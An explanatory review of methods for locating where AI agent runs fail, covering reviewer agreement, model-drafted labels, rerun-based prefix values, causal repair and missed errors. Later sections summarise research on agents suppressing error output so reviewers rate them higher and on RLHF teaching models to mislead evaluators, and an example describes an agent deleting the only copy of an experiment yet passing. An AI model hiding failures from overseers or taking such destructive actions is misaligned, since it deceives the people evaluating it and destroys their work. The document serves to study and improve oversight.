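In most of these projects, at least some runs get a second reviewer who works independently. When the two disagree, a third reviewer decides (Traverse), two experts go back to the records (LongRCA Bench), or the reviewers talk until they agree (TraceElephant and CUADebug). Teams often drop runs that remain unclear. LongRCA Bench dropped 60 of 1,200 runs in its final check, for this and other reasons.

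### Measuring agreement

If there are only a few possible answers, two reviewers will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

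Suppose two reviewers judge whether each of 100 runs contains a mistake. Both answer "yes" for 70 runs and "no" for 20, and they disagree on the other 10, five in each direction. Then p_o is 0.90. Each reviewer answered "yes" 75% of the time, so p_e = 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and:

κ = (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.73

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, 0.10 here. D_e is the chance that two answers drawn at random from all 200 would differ. With 150 "yes" and 50 "no" answers, that is 2 × 150 × 50 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.377, so α = 1 − 0.10 / 0.377 ≈ 0.73.

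The two statistics are nearly identical in this simple case, but alpha also works with more than two reviewers and with missing answers. It can count two marked steps that are close together as a smaller disagreement than two that are far apart, so an alpha for steps is hard to interpret without knowing how it treats distance. *Fleiss' kappa* is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for three or more reviewers.

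Reviewers are much less likely to agree by chance when they choose one step out of a hundred, so exact agreement and kappa are nearly equal. On coding runs, Qi and colleagues report that pairs of reviewers chose the same step 66.7% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67. Readers can therefore roughly compare benchmarks that report different statistics. For example, 40% exact agreement on very long runs would correspond to a kappa of about 0.4.

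### Why agreement varies so much

Agreement on LongRCA Bench is far lower than elsewhere. The two reviewers chose the same step in 40.3% of 310 pairs of annotations, and chose steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%.

| Runs | Typical length | Agreement on the step |
|---|---|---|
| LongRCA Bench | 156 steps | 40.3% exact |
| TraceElephant | 20–29 model calls in two of its three systems | α = 0.64 |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | 120 steps | κ = 0.67 |
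| Traverse | 31 steps | κ = 0.73 |
| CodeTracer | 20–44 steps, depending on the agent | κ = 0.73 |
| CUADebug | Up to 50 steps for most runs | 85.8% exact |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | 29 steps | κ = 0.91 |

Near misses explain little of the disagreement between reviewers on LongRCA Bench. Of the 185 pairs of reviewers who chose different steps, only 31 chose steps within five of each other. Many reviewers explained the failure differently. When both reviewers blamed the same agent in a team, they chose the same step 59% of the time, compared with 4% when they blamed different agents.

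Length is probably part of the reason, since longer runs contain more mistakes to choose from. In a pilot study of 50 failed runs, three reviewers working for Qi and colleagues found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, and the number rose with length. Of the errors outside the marked steps, the agents later repaired 62%, while 31% persisted to the end and 7% had no further effect.

To choose the right step, a reviewer has to recognise the errors and then work out what became of each one. The pilot reviewers agreed only moderately on which steps were errors (κ = 0.54) and even less on what became of them (κ = 0.38). Qi and colleagues' main results also fit this explanation, as agreement fell from 0.91 on short customer-service runs to 0.67 on long coding runs. But code may also be harder to follow than a conversation, so length may not be the only cause.

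A second reason is that some teams remove disputed runs before they calculate agreement. Qi and colleagues started with 110 coding runs, each with three reviewers, and dropped the 24 on which no two reviewers chose the same step. The 66.7% agreement is for the other 86 runs. Pairwise agreement on the dropped runs was zero by definition, so across all 110 it was 0.667 × 86 / 110, or about 52%. That is much closer to the LongRCA figure, which Zhang, Feng and colleagues calculated before anyone resolved the disputes.

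CodeTracer's reviewers were the paper's authors, who knew the tasks well and had reference solutions, and a second person annotated only a random 15% of the runs. TraceElephant's three reviewers each had at least a year's experience building and debugging agent systems. The paper describes dividing the runs among them in the first round, so it is unclear how many runs the alpha of 0.64 covers.

### Drafts written by a model

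Careful annotation is slow. Annotating a LongRCA run typically took 30 to 40 minutes, so the 1,343 annotations in the main round must have taken nearly 800 hours. The average web-search run collected by Liang and colleagues has 65,100 tokens, or very roughly 49,000 words, and would take more than three hours to read in full.

To save time, some teams have a language model read the run first. Liang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 propose a few places where the error might be and give reasons. A reviewer then checked, changed or rejected these proposals. Qi and colleagues gave their reviewers drafts from three models. The CUADebug reviewers could also see a model's proposed diagnosis.

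Such drafts can raise agreement without making reviewers more accurate, because two reviewers who accept the same wrong draft agree on the wrong step. Suppose two reviewers working without help would choose the same step in 40% of runs. If both accept the draft in half of the runs and work without help in the rest, their agreement rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%.

It is hard to tell how much the reviewers relied on the models' drafts. In Qi and colleagues' customer-service runs, the final label matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's draft 76.8% of the time and GPT-5.4's draft 53.2% of the time. On coding runs, it matched Gemini's draft 31.4% of the time and GPT-5.4's 55.8% of the time. Qi and colleagues point out that no single model consistently determined the labels, which is reassuring, but a high match rate could mean either that the draft was right or that the reviewers leaned on it. A team could find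 out which by hiding the drafts from a random half of its reviewers.

In Liang and colleagues' project, only one person annotated each run, so there is no agreement figure for the marked steps. The LongRCA team chose a safer kind of help by having a model summarise what happened in each part of the run without judging where the error was. The summaries make the run easier to navigate and give reviewers no answer to copy, although they could still leave out the important detail.

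### How well models reproduce the labels

On most of these benchmarks, models match the human label in fewer than half of the runs. On Traverse, the best of six frontier models found the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. On CUADebug, exact matches ranged from 17% to 47%, and the highest figure came from a group of only 30 runs. Liang and colleagues' system reached 44.9% with GPT-5.5. Qi and colleagues' system reached 52.8% on customer service but only 24.4% on coding.

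Long runs are again the hardest. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five existing methods found the marked step in 30% to 36% of Who&When runs but only 3% to 13% of LongRCA runs. A new method for long records raised the LongRCA figure to 24.1%. On a subset of 200 runs, it reached 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. The two benchmarks also contain different tasks, so length may not explain the whole gap. Newer models may do better.

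These scores look less bad when compared with agreement between human reviewers. On the 294 LongRCA runs that had more than one annotation, the new method matched a randomly chosen reviewer's step 23.5% of the time, while pairs of reviewers matched each other 40.3% of the time. A model as good as a typical reviewer would therefore score only about 40%.

Training on human labels also seems to help. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on step-by-step labels, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger frontier models. But a model trained this way will also learn any habits the reviewers share, including a habit of accepting drafts.

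### Designing such a review

A team reviewing failed runs must decide how many people should read each one. At 35 minutes per reading, one reviewer needs about 58 hours for 100 long runs. Having a second reviewer read a random 15% of them, as CodeTracer did, raises the total to 67 hours and gives a rough estimate of agreement. If two people read every run and a third reads the 60% on which they disagree, the total is about 152 hours. The extra time is justified for a benchmark whose labels others will treat as correct. A team that only wants ideas about what to fix can use one reviewer per run and the 15% sample. Either team should report the agreement measured before reviewers discuss their answers, and include the runs it later dropped.

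Deciding whether to hide the outcome from reviewers is harder. Reviewers can't trace a failure back to its cause if they don't know about it, but knowing about it can make a reasonable decision look like a mistake. Rahman and colleagues told their reviewers to judge without hindsight, but people may find that difficult. One solution is to have reviewers go through each run twice. The first time, they don't know the outcome and mark every action that was wrong on the evidence available at the time. They save their answers, learn how the run ended, and then mark the step that best explains the result.

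Hiding the outcome also lets a team mix in successful runs, which may contain serious errors. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long experiment, and the benchmark scored the task as solved.

Reviewers should also be able to answer "no mistake". If the form requires a step, a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has to mark one anyway. CUADebug's reviewers attributed 10 of the 204 failed runs to the task's specification or scoring. Liang and colleagues' reviewers discarded about a quarter of the 1,674 failed runs they received. Their reasons included ambiguous questions, correct answers that the scoring program had rejected, and runs with several equally important errors.

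For runs of that last kind, allowing several marked steps is better than discarding the run or forcing reviewers to choose one step. Liang and colleagues also let reviewers mark a short range, about four messages on average, when neighbouring steps were equally good answers. Counting any step in the range as correct raised their best system's score from 44.9% to 58.7%. In the trip example, the reviewer who marked step 74 would also have been right if the range had been 73 to 77.

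Many disagreements about definitions disappear if the form asks for each kind of step separately. A completed record for the flight example could look like this:

| Question | Reviewer's entry |
|---|---|
| First mistake, judged without the outcome | Step 2: reserved a seat for the wrong day |
| Did the agent repair it? | Yes, at step 3 |
| Earliest unrepaired error that explains the failure | Step 4: recorded the wrong fee |
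| Missed chances to catch it | Step 5: approved without opening the search results |
| Evidence | Step 3 lists a $140 fee for the 7 a.m. flight, and step 4 records $60 |
| Better action | Record the correct fees and choose the 10 a.m. flight |
| Other steps that fit equally well | None |
| Confidence | High |

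## Testing a marked error by rerunning the agent

In the flight example, the reviewer blamed step 4, where the agent recorded the wrong fee. That is still an opinion based on reading, but a team can test it. They restore everything to the moment just before step 4 and let the agent continue many times, then do the same from the moment just after step 4. If the agent usually succeeds from the first point and usually fails from the second, step 4 caused the failure.

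Readers often mark a symptom of an error instead of the error itself because the trouble gets more visible as a run goes on. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, describe a run in which a wrong click at step 12 took the agent to an irrelevant web page, and its later attempts to recover also went wrong. They call this *downstream contamination*, in which later steps affected by a mistake can look worse than the mistake.

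Like Who&When, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step through an imagined rerun with one action corrected. But its method has a model estimate the answer by reading the log, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They argue that a claim about what caused a failure requires actually rerunning the agent, because a reader of the log can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run.

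### Prefix values

The *prefix value* V(hₜ) is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from its history hₜ, meaning everything up to and including step t, with the steps it has left. The drop at step t is:

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

The table gives invented values for the flight example. It omits step 7, where the agent reports success, because the run has already failed by then.

| Step | What happens | Chance of success afterwards | Drop (points) |
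|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 70% | – |
| 1 | Looks up the booking | 70% | 0 |
| 2 | Reserves a seat for the wrong day | 60% | 10 |
| 3 | Releases it and finds the right flights | 70% | −10 |
| 4 | Records the wrong fee | 20% | 50 |
| 5 | Second agent approves without checking | 5% | 15 |
| 6 | Books the $140 flight | 0% | 5 |

The drops add up to 0 + 10 − 10 + 50 + 15 + 5 = 70, the chance of success at the start. The sum equals the starting chance in every failed run, because each value between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, and the last value is zero. The drops therefore divide the blame among the steps, and a negative drop marks a recovery.

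The decisive step is the one where the chance of success drops most, here step 4. The point of no return is the step from which that chance stays near zero, which is step 5 if "near zero" means at most 15%. The first mistake was at step 2, and the customer would only notice the charge from step 6.

A drop compares an action with what this agent would usually do at that point. When the environment responds predictably, the drop is exactly the negative of the action's advantage, which MacGlashan and colleagues used to explain human praise. The drop is therefore large when a choice is unusually bad for this agent, but there is no drop if the agent makes the same bad choice every time.

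### Curves for 47 failed runs

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured such curves for coding agents on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In each task, an agent has to fix a reported problem in real software, and tests check the result. The main agent ran on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, with up to 100 steps per run.

The agent attempted each task eight times and succeeded in 68% of runs. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. The researchers took failed runs only from the 21 tasks with two to six successes. An error can barely lower the chance of success on a task the agent almost never solves.

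To restore a state, they started a fresh copy of the software environment and reran the recorded commands, checking the outputs and changed files against the original run at every step. This worked for 70 of 94 runs. Most of the others printed values that change each time, such as random tokens.

They then built each curve in stages:

1. Run eight continuations from every fifth step, and from every tenth after step 50.
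2. Where two neighbouring points differ by at least 25 percentage points, test the midpoint, and repeat to narrow down the drop.
3. Raise the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32.
4. Look for the point of no return by running 24 continuations from points with no successes so far. If all 24 fail, the upper confidence limit for the chance of success is about 10%, which is below the cutoff of 15%. A single success would raise it to 19%.
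5. Run at least 16 continuations on each side of every step that an AI judge had marked.

The 47 curves took 15,576 continuations, or about 331 each. In 17 of the runs, one drop accounted for at least half of the loss, a pattern Shen and colleagues call a "cliff". The other 30 were "erosion", with the loss spread over several steps.

Four OpenAI models acted as judges and marked the first mistake in each run. They gave 162 labels and answered "no mistake" 26 times.

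| Position of the label | Number of labels |
|---|---|
| Before the decisive step | 67 |
| On the decisive step | 7 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 43 |

Some judges marked the same steps, so there were 95 different steps to test. At 64 of them (67%), the agent's chance of success did not drop. It dropped by less than 20 points at 27, and by 20 or more at only four.

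One run shows how a reader can miss the decisive step. The agent was fixing a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. At step 5 it read the right part of the code, and 9 of 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6 it decided that the problem was in a different part and searched for that instead, and all 32 continuations from there failed. The search itself was harmless, but the agent had committed to the wrong diagnosis. Three judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated that diagnosis in full, and the fourth marked step 49, a test run that passed. Across all 47 runs, 35 decisive steps came no later than the agent's first change to the code.

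All seven hits came from three runs, and two of the judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, were hardly independent, since they chose the same answer for 52 of 57 runs. The decisive step is also hard to measure. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time. A judge who always knew the true step would therefore match the measured one on roughly 45 of 162 labels, which is still far more than seven.

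The "no drop" result is also less precise than it looks. With 16 continuations on each side of the step, a step that really lowered the chance of success from 40% to 30% would show no drop about a third of the time. And once there is almost no chance of success left, a later step can hardly show a drop.

### One human annotator

Shen and colleagues also had one person with a software-engineering background label 30 failed and 10 successful runs without knowing the outcomes, the curves or the judges' answers. This person wrongly found a mistake in one successful run, while GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each did so in eight. For the failed runs, the person answered "no mistake" in seven and marked a step in the other 23. Of the 23 marked steps, two were the decisive step and 10 came after the point of no return.

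The researchers ran no extra continuations for the person's labels, so they could measure the drop at only 10 of them. Five of the 10 showed no drop, but with so few labels, the true share without a drop could easily be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. The 10 also weren't a random sample, because the data for them existed mainly where an AI judge had marked a nearby step.

Results from one annotator can show that a careful human reader sometimes marks steps as errors when they caused no measurable loss, but not how often reviewers in general do this or whether people do better than models. Trained reviewers often disagree about long runs, so a second annotator might have produced quite different results.

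### Restarting from the measured point

A curve can also indicate when to abandon a run and start again. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step at which a fresh run, limited to the steps that remain, has a chance of success at least 10 points higher than continuing. They estimated how often the agent would succeed under different restart rules:

| Restart at | Success on runs that had failed | Success on a random run |
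|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 44% |
| Measured restart point | 29% | 57% |
| Decisive step | 26% | 56% |
| Point of no return | 20% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 32% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra's label | 32% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5's label | 16% | 36% |
| o3's label | 12% | 41% |
| Step 10, always | 37% | 37% |

On random runs, restarting from the measured point helped, while restarting from the judges' labels made results worse. But on failed runs alone, the labels from GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did slightly better than the measured point. Their labels did worse overall because these judges also found mistakes in most successful runs, and restarting those runs lost some of the successes.

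The researchers had curves only for failed runs, so they assumed that a rule based on measured values would never restart a run that was going to succeed, and would therefore avoid this loss. This assumption favours the measured rules, so the failed-run column gives a fairer idea of how well the labels locate a good place to restart.

Shen and colleagues then restarted the agent in the 30 runs that had a restart point, with eight fresh attempts each. The agent succeeded in 39% of the attempts, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. Thirteen of the restart points were at step 0, before the agent had done anything, so restarting and continuing were the same thing. As expected, the two rates were nearly identical, at 26% and 27%. The gain came from the other 17 points, where restarting succeeded 49% of the time and continuing 25%.

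A few fresh attempts would take far less compute than 331 continuations, so nobody would measure a whole curve to fix one run. A live system would need a way to estimate the prefix value with little compute, and the curves could help train or check that estimator.

### Why a successful rerun needs a control

If an agent succeeds on a single rerun after a reviewer corrects the marked step, the correction may have worked, or the agent may have been lucky. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, reran 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings, and 39 failed at least once. They also reran 536 failed runs from the start with no changes, and 6.9% succeeded within three attempts.

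In one case, a team of agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The pages they retrieved didn't contain the figures. In a plain rerun, the agents still gave the accepted answer, 30%, but said they had relied on general historical patterns. The score changed from failure to success even though the fault remained.

Luan and colleagues got better results by replaying a run up to a suspicious step and adding an instruction based on what looked wrong there. This repaired 20.2% of the failures in one attempt. Intervening at a random step repaired 3.7%, and intervening at the last step repaired 1.3%. Those two comparisons did not include the specific instruction, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from choosing the right step.

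Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build a control into the score. A model reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The program restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is:

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

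This differs from a drop in prefix value, which compares the original action with the agent's usual behaviour. Two invented cases show why it matters:

| | Wrong fee recorded | Car drives on past an ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Success when resumed before the action | 70% | 0% |
| Success after the original action | 20% | 0% |
| Success after a better action | 90% | 95% |
| Drop in prefix value | 50 points | 0 points |
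| Causal repair | 70 points | 95 points |

For the car, success means letting the ambulance through. The car always drives on, so its chance of success is already zero before the decision, and rerunning it from there can't show that the decision was a mistake. Only replacing the action shows that pulling over would have helped. So for blind spots, a team needs a reviewer to supply a better action as well as mark the bad one.

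### What ReplayRCA found

The benchmark uses a simulated back office in which agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. A program checks the final state, and every restored run must reproduce the original outputs exactly. Canale and Soulis collected 62 failures, averaging 66 steps. In each case, the agent had also failed at least two of three attempts at the same task and rarely recovered in placebo reruns.

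In one run, an agent handling late deliveries failed to send the customer a complete email. Thirteen models each proposed a repair, including these:

| Proposed action | Success after replacement | Success after original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a new email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Look up an order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
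| Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Change the refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Repairs at steps 34 and 43 both worked, although only one of them would have matched a label. But with just five reruns, chance can easily shift a single score by 20 points or more.

The average causal repair across all 62 failures ranged from 32 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51 for Grok 4.7. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. The placebo, which replayed the original action at a random step, led to success 28% of the time. A test without it could have credited those successes to the repair. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, possibly because they combined several mistakes.

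In the benchmark, five models also watched runs live, without knowing how they would end. Each could replace one action just before it became irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions raised success on the failing runs by 31 points, compared with 45 points when it read the same runs afterwards. It often stepped in early and had the agent look something up, but the agent could still repeat its mistake after that. The three other models tested both ways showed no significant difference between live and after-the-fact intervention.

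Canale and Soulis state that a step whose correction saves the run isn't necessarily the root cause of the failure. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step may save the run, but developers would probably want to know about step 5 to stop the problem from recurring. The results also come from a single simulated environment, one agent produced 41 of the 62 failures, and no human reviewers took part.

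### The last-step shortcut

Agreement with labels can also be misleading because a rule can often match them without using the contents of the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always names the last step. On three sets of customer-service failures, it matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

Most of these agents had stopped too early, for example by transferring the customer to a person when they could still have solved the problem. No single action had ruined the run, so by convention the label went to the step where the agent gave up, usually the last one.

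Naagarajan and Streif looked for failures with a real turning point, meaning the agent's earliest change to the database after which even the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had one. On such failures, the last-step rule did little better than chance. Their test checks whether any agent could still succeed, while a prefix value measures how likely this agent is to succeed. In the flight example, success stays possible until the irreversible booking at step 6, although the agent's own chance had already fallen to 5%.

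The shortcut doesn't work everywhere. On the two parts of Who&When, the best position-only rule was right 12% and 16% of the time. In ReplayRCA, forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step cut its score from 45 to 28 points. A team that scores reviewers against labels should therefore report how much they improve on the best position-only rule. If a reviewer matches 70% of the labels but always picking the last step matches 67%, there is little evidence that the reviewer can find errors.

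### Editing a message and trying again

The reruns described so far were automatic, but AGDebugger lets a person rerun a team of language-model agents by hand. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues designed the tool, which they describe in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), after interviewing five Microsoft developers. The developers complained about reading long logs and having to restart whole runs to test one change.

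The tool saves each agent's state before every message. A developer can go back to any message, edit it, and let the agents continue from there. The screen shows each new attempt as a branch beside the original, so the developer can compare them.

In the first part of a user study, six people looked for errors in two failed runs, one with AGDebugger and one with a reduced version that didn't allow edits. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit. Five preferred the full tool, mainly because it allowed edits, but their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both versions.

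In the second part, eight other people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer a failing team to the right answer. One task was to find how many at bats the Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 season had that year. Participants made 24 edits, of which 14 added more specific instructions, such as telling the web-browsing agent to sort the table first. The rest simplified an instruction or changed the plan.

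Only two of the eight got the right answer, and both had edited messages near the start of the run. Participants still rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5. The study shows that people like working this way and can use it to explore their guesses, but not that they find more errors.

Several participants couldn't tell whether an edit had worked. Suppose the agents would succeed 30% of the time without the edit, a good edit would raise this to 80%, and the developer thinks the edit is equally likely to be good or useless. One successful rerun raises the probability that the edit is good from 50% to 73%. Four successes in five reruns raise it to 94%. A developer who doesn't know the 30% rate can measure it by rerunning the agents with the unedited message.

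### Errors that a rerun won't show

A step can be wrong without lowering the agent's measured chance of success. The agent may usually recover from the error, as it did from the wrong reservation at step 2. It may already have had no chance of succeeding, or it may make the same error in every rerun. The success test may also not measure the harm. Rahman and colleagues' agent deleted the only copy of an experiment and still passed, so a curve based on that test might show no drop at the deletion. A team can measure a different outcome, such as the chance of finishing without breaking a rule, but someone has to write down the rule first.

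A large drop doesn't prove that an action was unacceptable, either. The search in the Matplotlib run was reasonable in itself. A drop also includes the effect of the environment's response, so if a website fails, the agent's chances may fall even though it did nothing wrong. Reruns measure an action's consequences, and a reviewer still has to judge whether the action was acceptable given the information the agent had.

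The values also apply only to the agent and step limit used to measure them, so an old curve no longer describes an agent after a team updates it. Shen and colleagues repeated their study with a weaker agent, which succeeded in 34% of runs. Its labels showed a similar pattern, with no drop at 63% of them, but restarting from the measured point raised success by only 5 points, compared with 13 for the main agent. For 10 of the main agent's runs, they repeated the first stage and gave every continuation a full 100 steps. The decisive step moved later in four of those runs, so some of the apparent damage came from running out of steps.

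### Cost and restoration

Testing one marked step takes far fewer reruns than measuring a curve, but the number depends on the size of the effect. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 40% to 10% takes about 30 reruns on each side of the step. For a fall from 40% to 30%, it takes about 350. It therefore makes sense to test the steps that reviewers believe ruined the run and skip those with small effects.

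Restoring the state is often a bigger obstacle than the cost of the reruns. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 test cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference. The final outcomes had matched even before this fix, so checking only success or failure would have missed the problem. Restored copies should be compared with the original run, because they can all share the same mistake.

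Websites are even harder to restore. In one of Luan and colleagues' runs, Wikipedia answered a request the first time and refused it during the replay. AGDebugger restores its web browser only approximately, by saving the address and the position on the page. That is good enough for exploring an idea, but a small difference between two success rates could come from a change in the page rather than from the edit.

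Some actions can't be undone. Epperson and colleagues give the example of sending an email. Rerunning such actions requires a test system with fake recipients and a copy of the data. For a car, it requires a simulator that includes the ambulance, the siren and the space at the roadside.

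## Errors that reviewers miss, and what AI assistance changes

Rerunning an agent can only test errors that somebody has marked. Reviewers miss errors for different reasons, and each reason needs its own remedy. For example, reading the log more carefully won't reveal a failure that wasn't logged, and a fuller log won't help much if the agent's wrong answer is more convincing than the right one.

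### When the log leaves something out

Most methods for learning from preference comparisons assume that people saw everything that mattered in the two runs. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop this assumption. In their model, the reviewer sees only part of a run, such as a log, and forms a belief about what really happened. The reviewer then judges the run by its expected value under that belief:

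apparent value of a log = Σ B(run | log) × G(run)

G(run) is the true total reward of a run, and B(run | log) is the probability the reviewer assigns to that run after reading the log. The sum covers every run that could have produced the log. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts the reviewer's choices from apparent values, and training on enough of those choices produces the policy with the highest apparent value.

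In their main example, an agent has to install graphics card drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on the card. The CUDA installation can fail. The reviewer reads only the log, so the agent can hide a failure by adding a few characters to its command that discard any error message.

| What happened | What the log contains | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers and CUDA installed | Two successes | 11 |
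| Drivers installed, CUDA not attempted | One success | 1 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | One success, one error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | One success | −4 − r |

The penalty r is how much the reviewer would mind the hiding if they knew about it. Suppose r is 1 and the reviewer thinks a log with one success is equally likely to mean "not attempted" or "failed and hidden". The log's apparent value is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is higher than the −4 of an honest failure. The formula predicts that a reviewer comparing the two failed runs will prefer the one with the hidden error 88% of the time, while someone who knew about the hiding would prefer the honest one 73% of the time.

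If the installation works half the time, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The feedback therefore favours hiding the failure, although nobody wanted that and the model doesn't assume that the agent intends to deceive anyone. If p is the probability the reviewer assigns to a hidden failure when a log shows one success, hiding gets better feedback than reporting whenever 1 − p(5 + r) > −4, or p < 5 / (5 + r). With r = 1, the reviewer would have to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before reporting got better feedback. When Lang and colleagues trained an agent on simulated feedback, it switched from hiding to reporting at the predicted threshold.

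A more suspicious reviewer also penalises innocent silence, so suspicion isn't a complete solution. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the agent should stop after the drivers. A reviewer who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure would value stopping at −4.4. Trying openly is worth −2.5, so the feedback favours an attempt that isn't worth making. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, where an agent gives up real value to make a better impression. They prove a result for cases where each state always produces the same observation. If a policy is best according to the feedback but not in reality, it must show either overjustification or inflated performance compared with a truly best policy that the feedback doesn't favour.

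The researchers also tried building the reviewer's beliefs into the training method. This produced the right policy in three of four test cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth, which is the case shown in the tables. Successful installations look the same to the reviewer whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback couldn't determine a separate value for each kind.

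Fuller logs address the problem more directly. The system can save every command's error output where the agent can't change it. To estimate how many errors reviewers miss because the usual log is incomplete, a team can give the same random sample of runs to two groups of reviewers, one with the usual log and one with the full record. If the first group finds 12 errors in 200 runs and the second finds 20, the usual log probably lacks the evidence needed to find a substantial share of the errors. For a car, the comparison might use video with and without sound, since silent video omits evidence such as sirens.

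The team can also use the full records to measure how often a run with a clean log actually failed, and tell reviewers that rate. In the model, a perfectly rational reviewer who knew exactly how the agent behaved would judge its average performance correctly. Real reviewers won't reach that standard, but they can do better than guessing.

### When the outcome comes late

A reviewer who sees every step can still blame the wrong one. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, looked for this error in a naval strategy game. Participants commanded five aircraft and defended their own carrier while attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend, and another recommended how many should attack. Participants made one decision a minute, with 30 seconds for each, in games of up to seven minutes.

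Thirty people took part, and the analysis covers 26 of them. Each played two practice games and six that counted. The researchers classified how each person defended and attacked in every game, then checked what that person changed in the next one.

Defence timing affected the score most. Sending defenders late and gradually worked best, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, participants often kept their defensive strategy and attacked later instead. Among those who kept the same overall strategy, changes in attack timing were significantly associated with the previous result (p = 0.002). Attack timing had a comparatively small effect on the score, so many of these participants were changing something that had contributed little to their poor results.

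Parakh and Feigh suggest that participants associated losing with too little defence and therefore held aircraft back. This is plausible, but the study measured blame only through what people did next. The researchers also asked participants when each adviser had been wrong, but did not analyse the answers. The "right" strategy was the one that scored best in these games. No version of the experiment gave immediate feedback, so it can't show that the delay caused the mistakes. Time pressure and having two advisers may have contributed.

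Reviewers with a recording have an easier job because they can pause and go back. But long runs pose a similar problem for them, since the mistake may come dozens of steps before the end, and reviewers remember the agent's last few actions best.

A team can plant errors to test whether reviewers are more likely to miss an error that occurs long before the visible failure. It could take 40 runs, plant an error within five steps of the failure in 20 of them and at least 50 steps before it in the rest, and ask reviewers which step caused the failure. If reviewers choose the planted step in 16 of the first 20 runs but only 7 of the others, the team should not rely on their verdicts about early steps without a rerun. The errors should be similar in kind, because otherwise the early ones might just be harder to recognise. The team should also rerun the agent to confirm that each planted error causes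 the failure.

### When wrong work is convincing

Training on human approval rewards work that people accept, which can include work whose errors are harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to hide errors in this way without anyone intending it. One small language model answered questions about long passages, and another wrote programs. People judged answers from each model's versions before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

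For the questions about passages, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers after reading the model's argument for one of them. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. The training reward for the questions came from a model of either how people judged this task or their general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the reward came from passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

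| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

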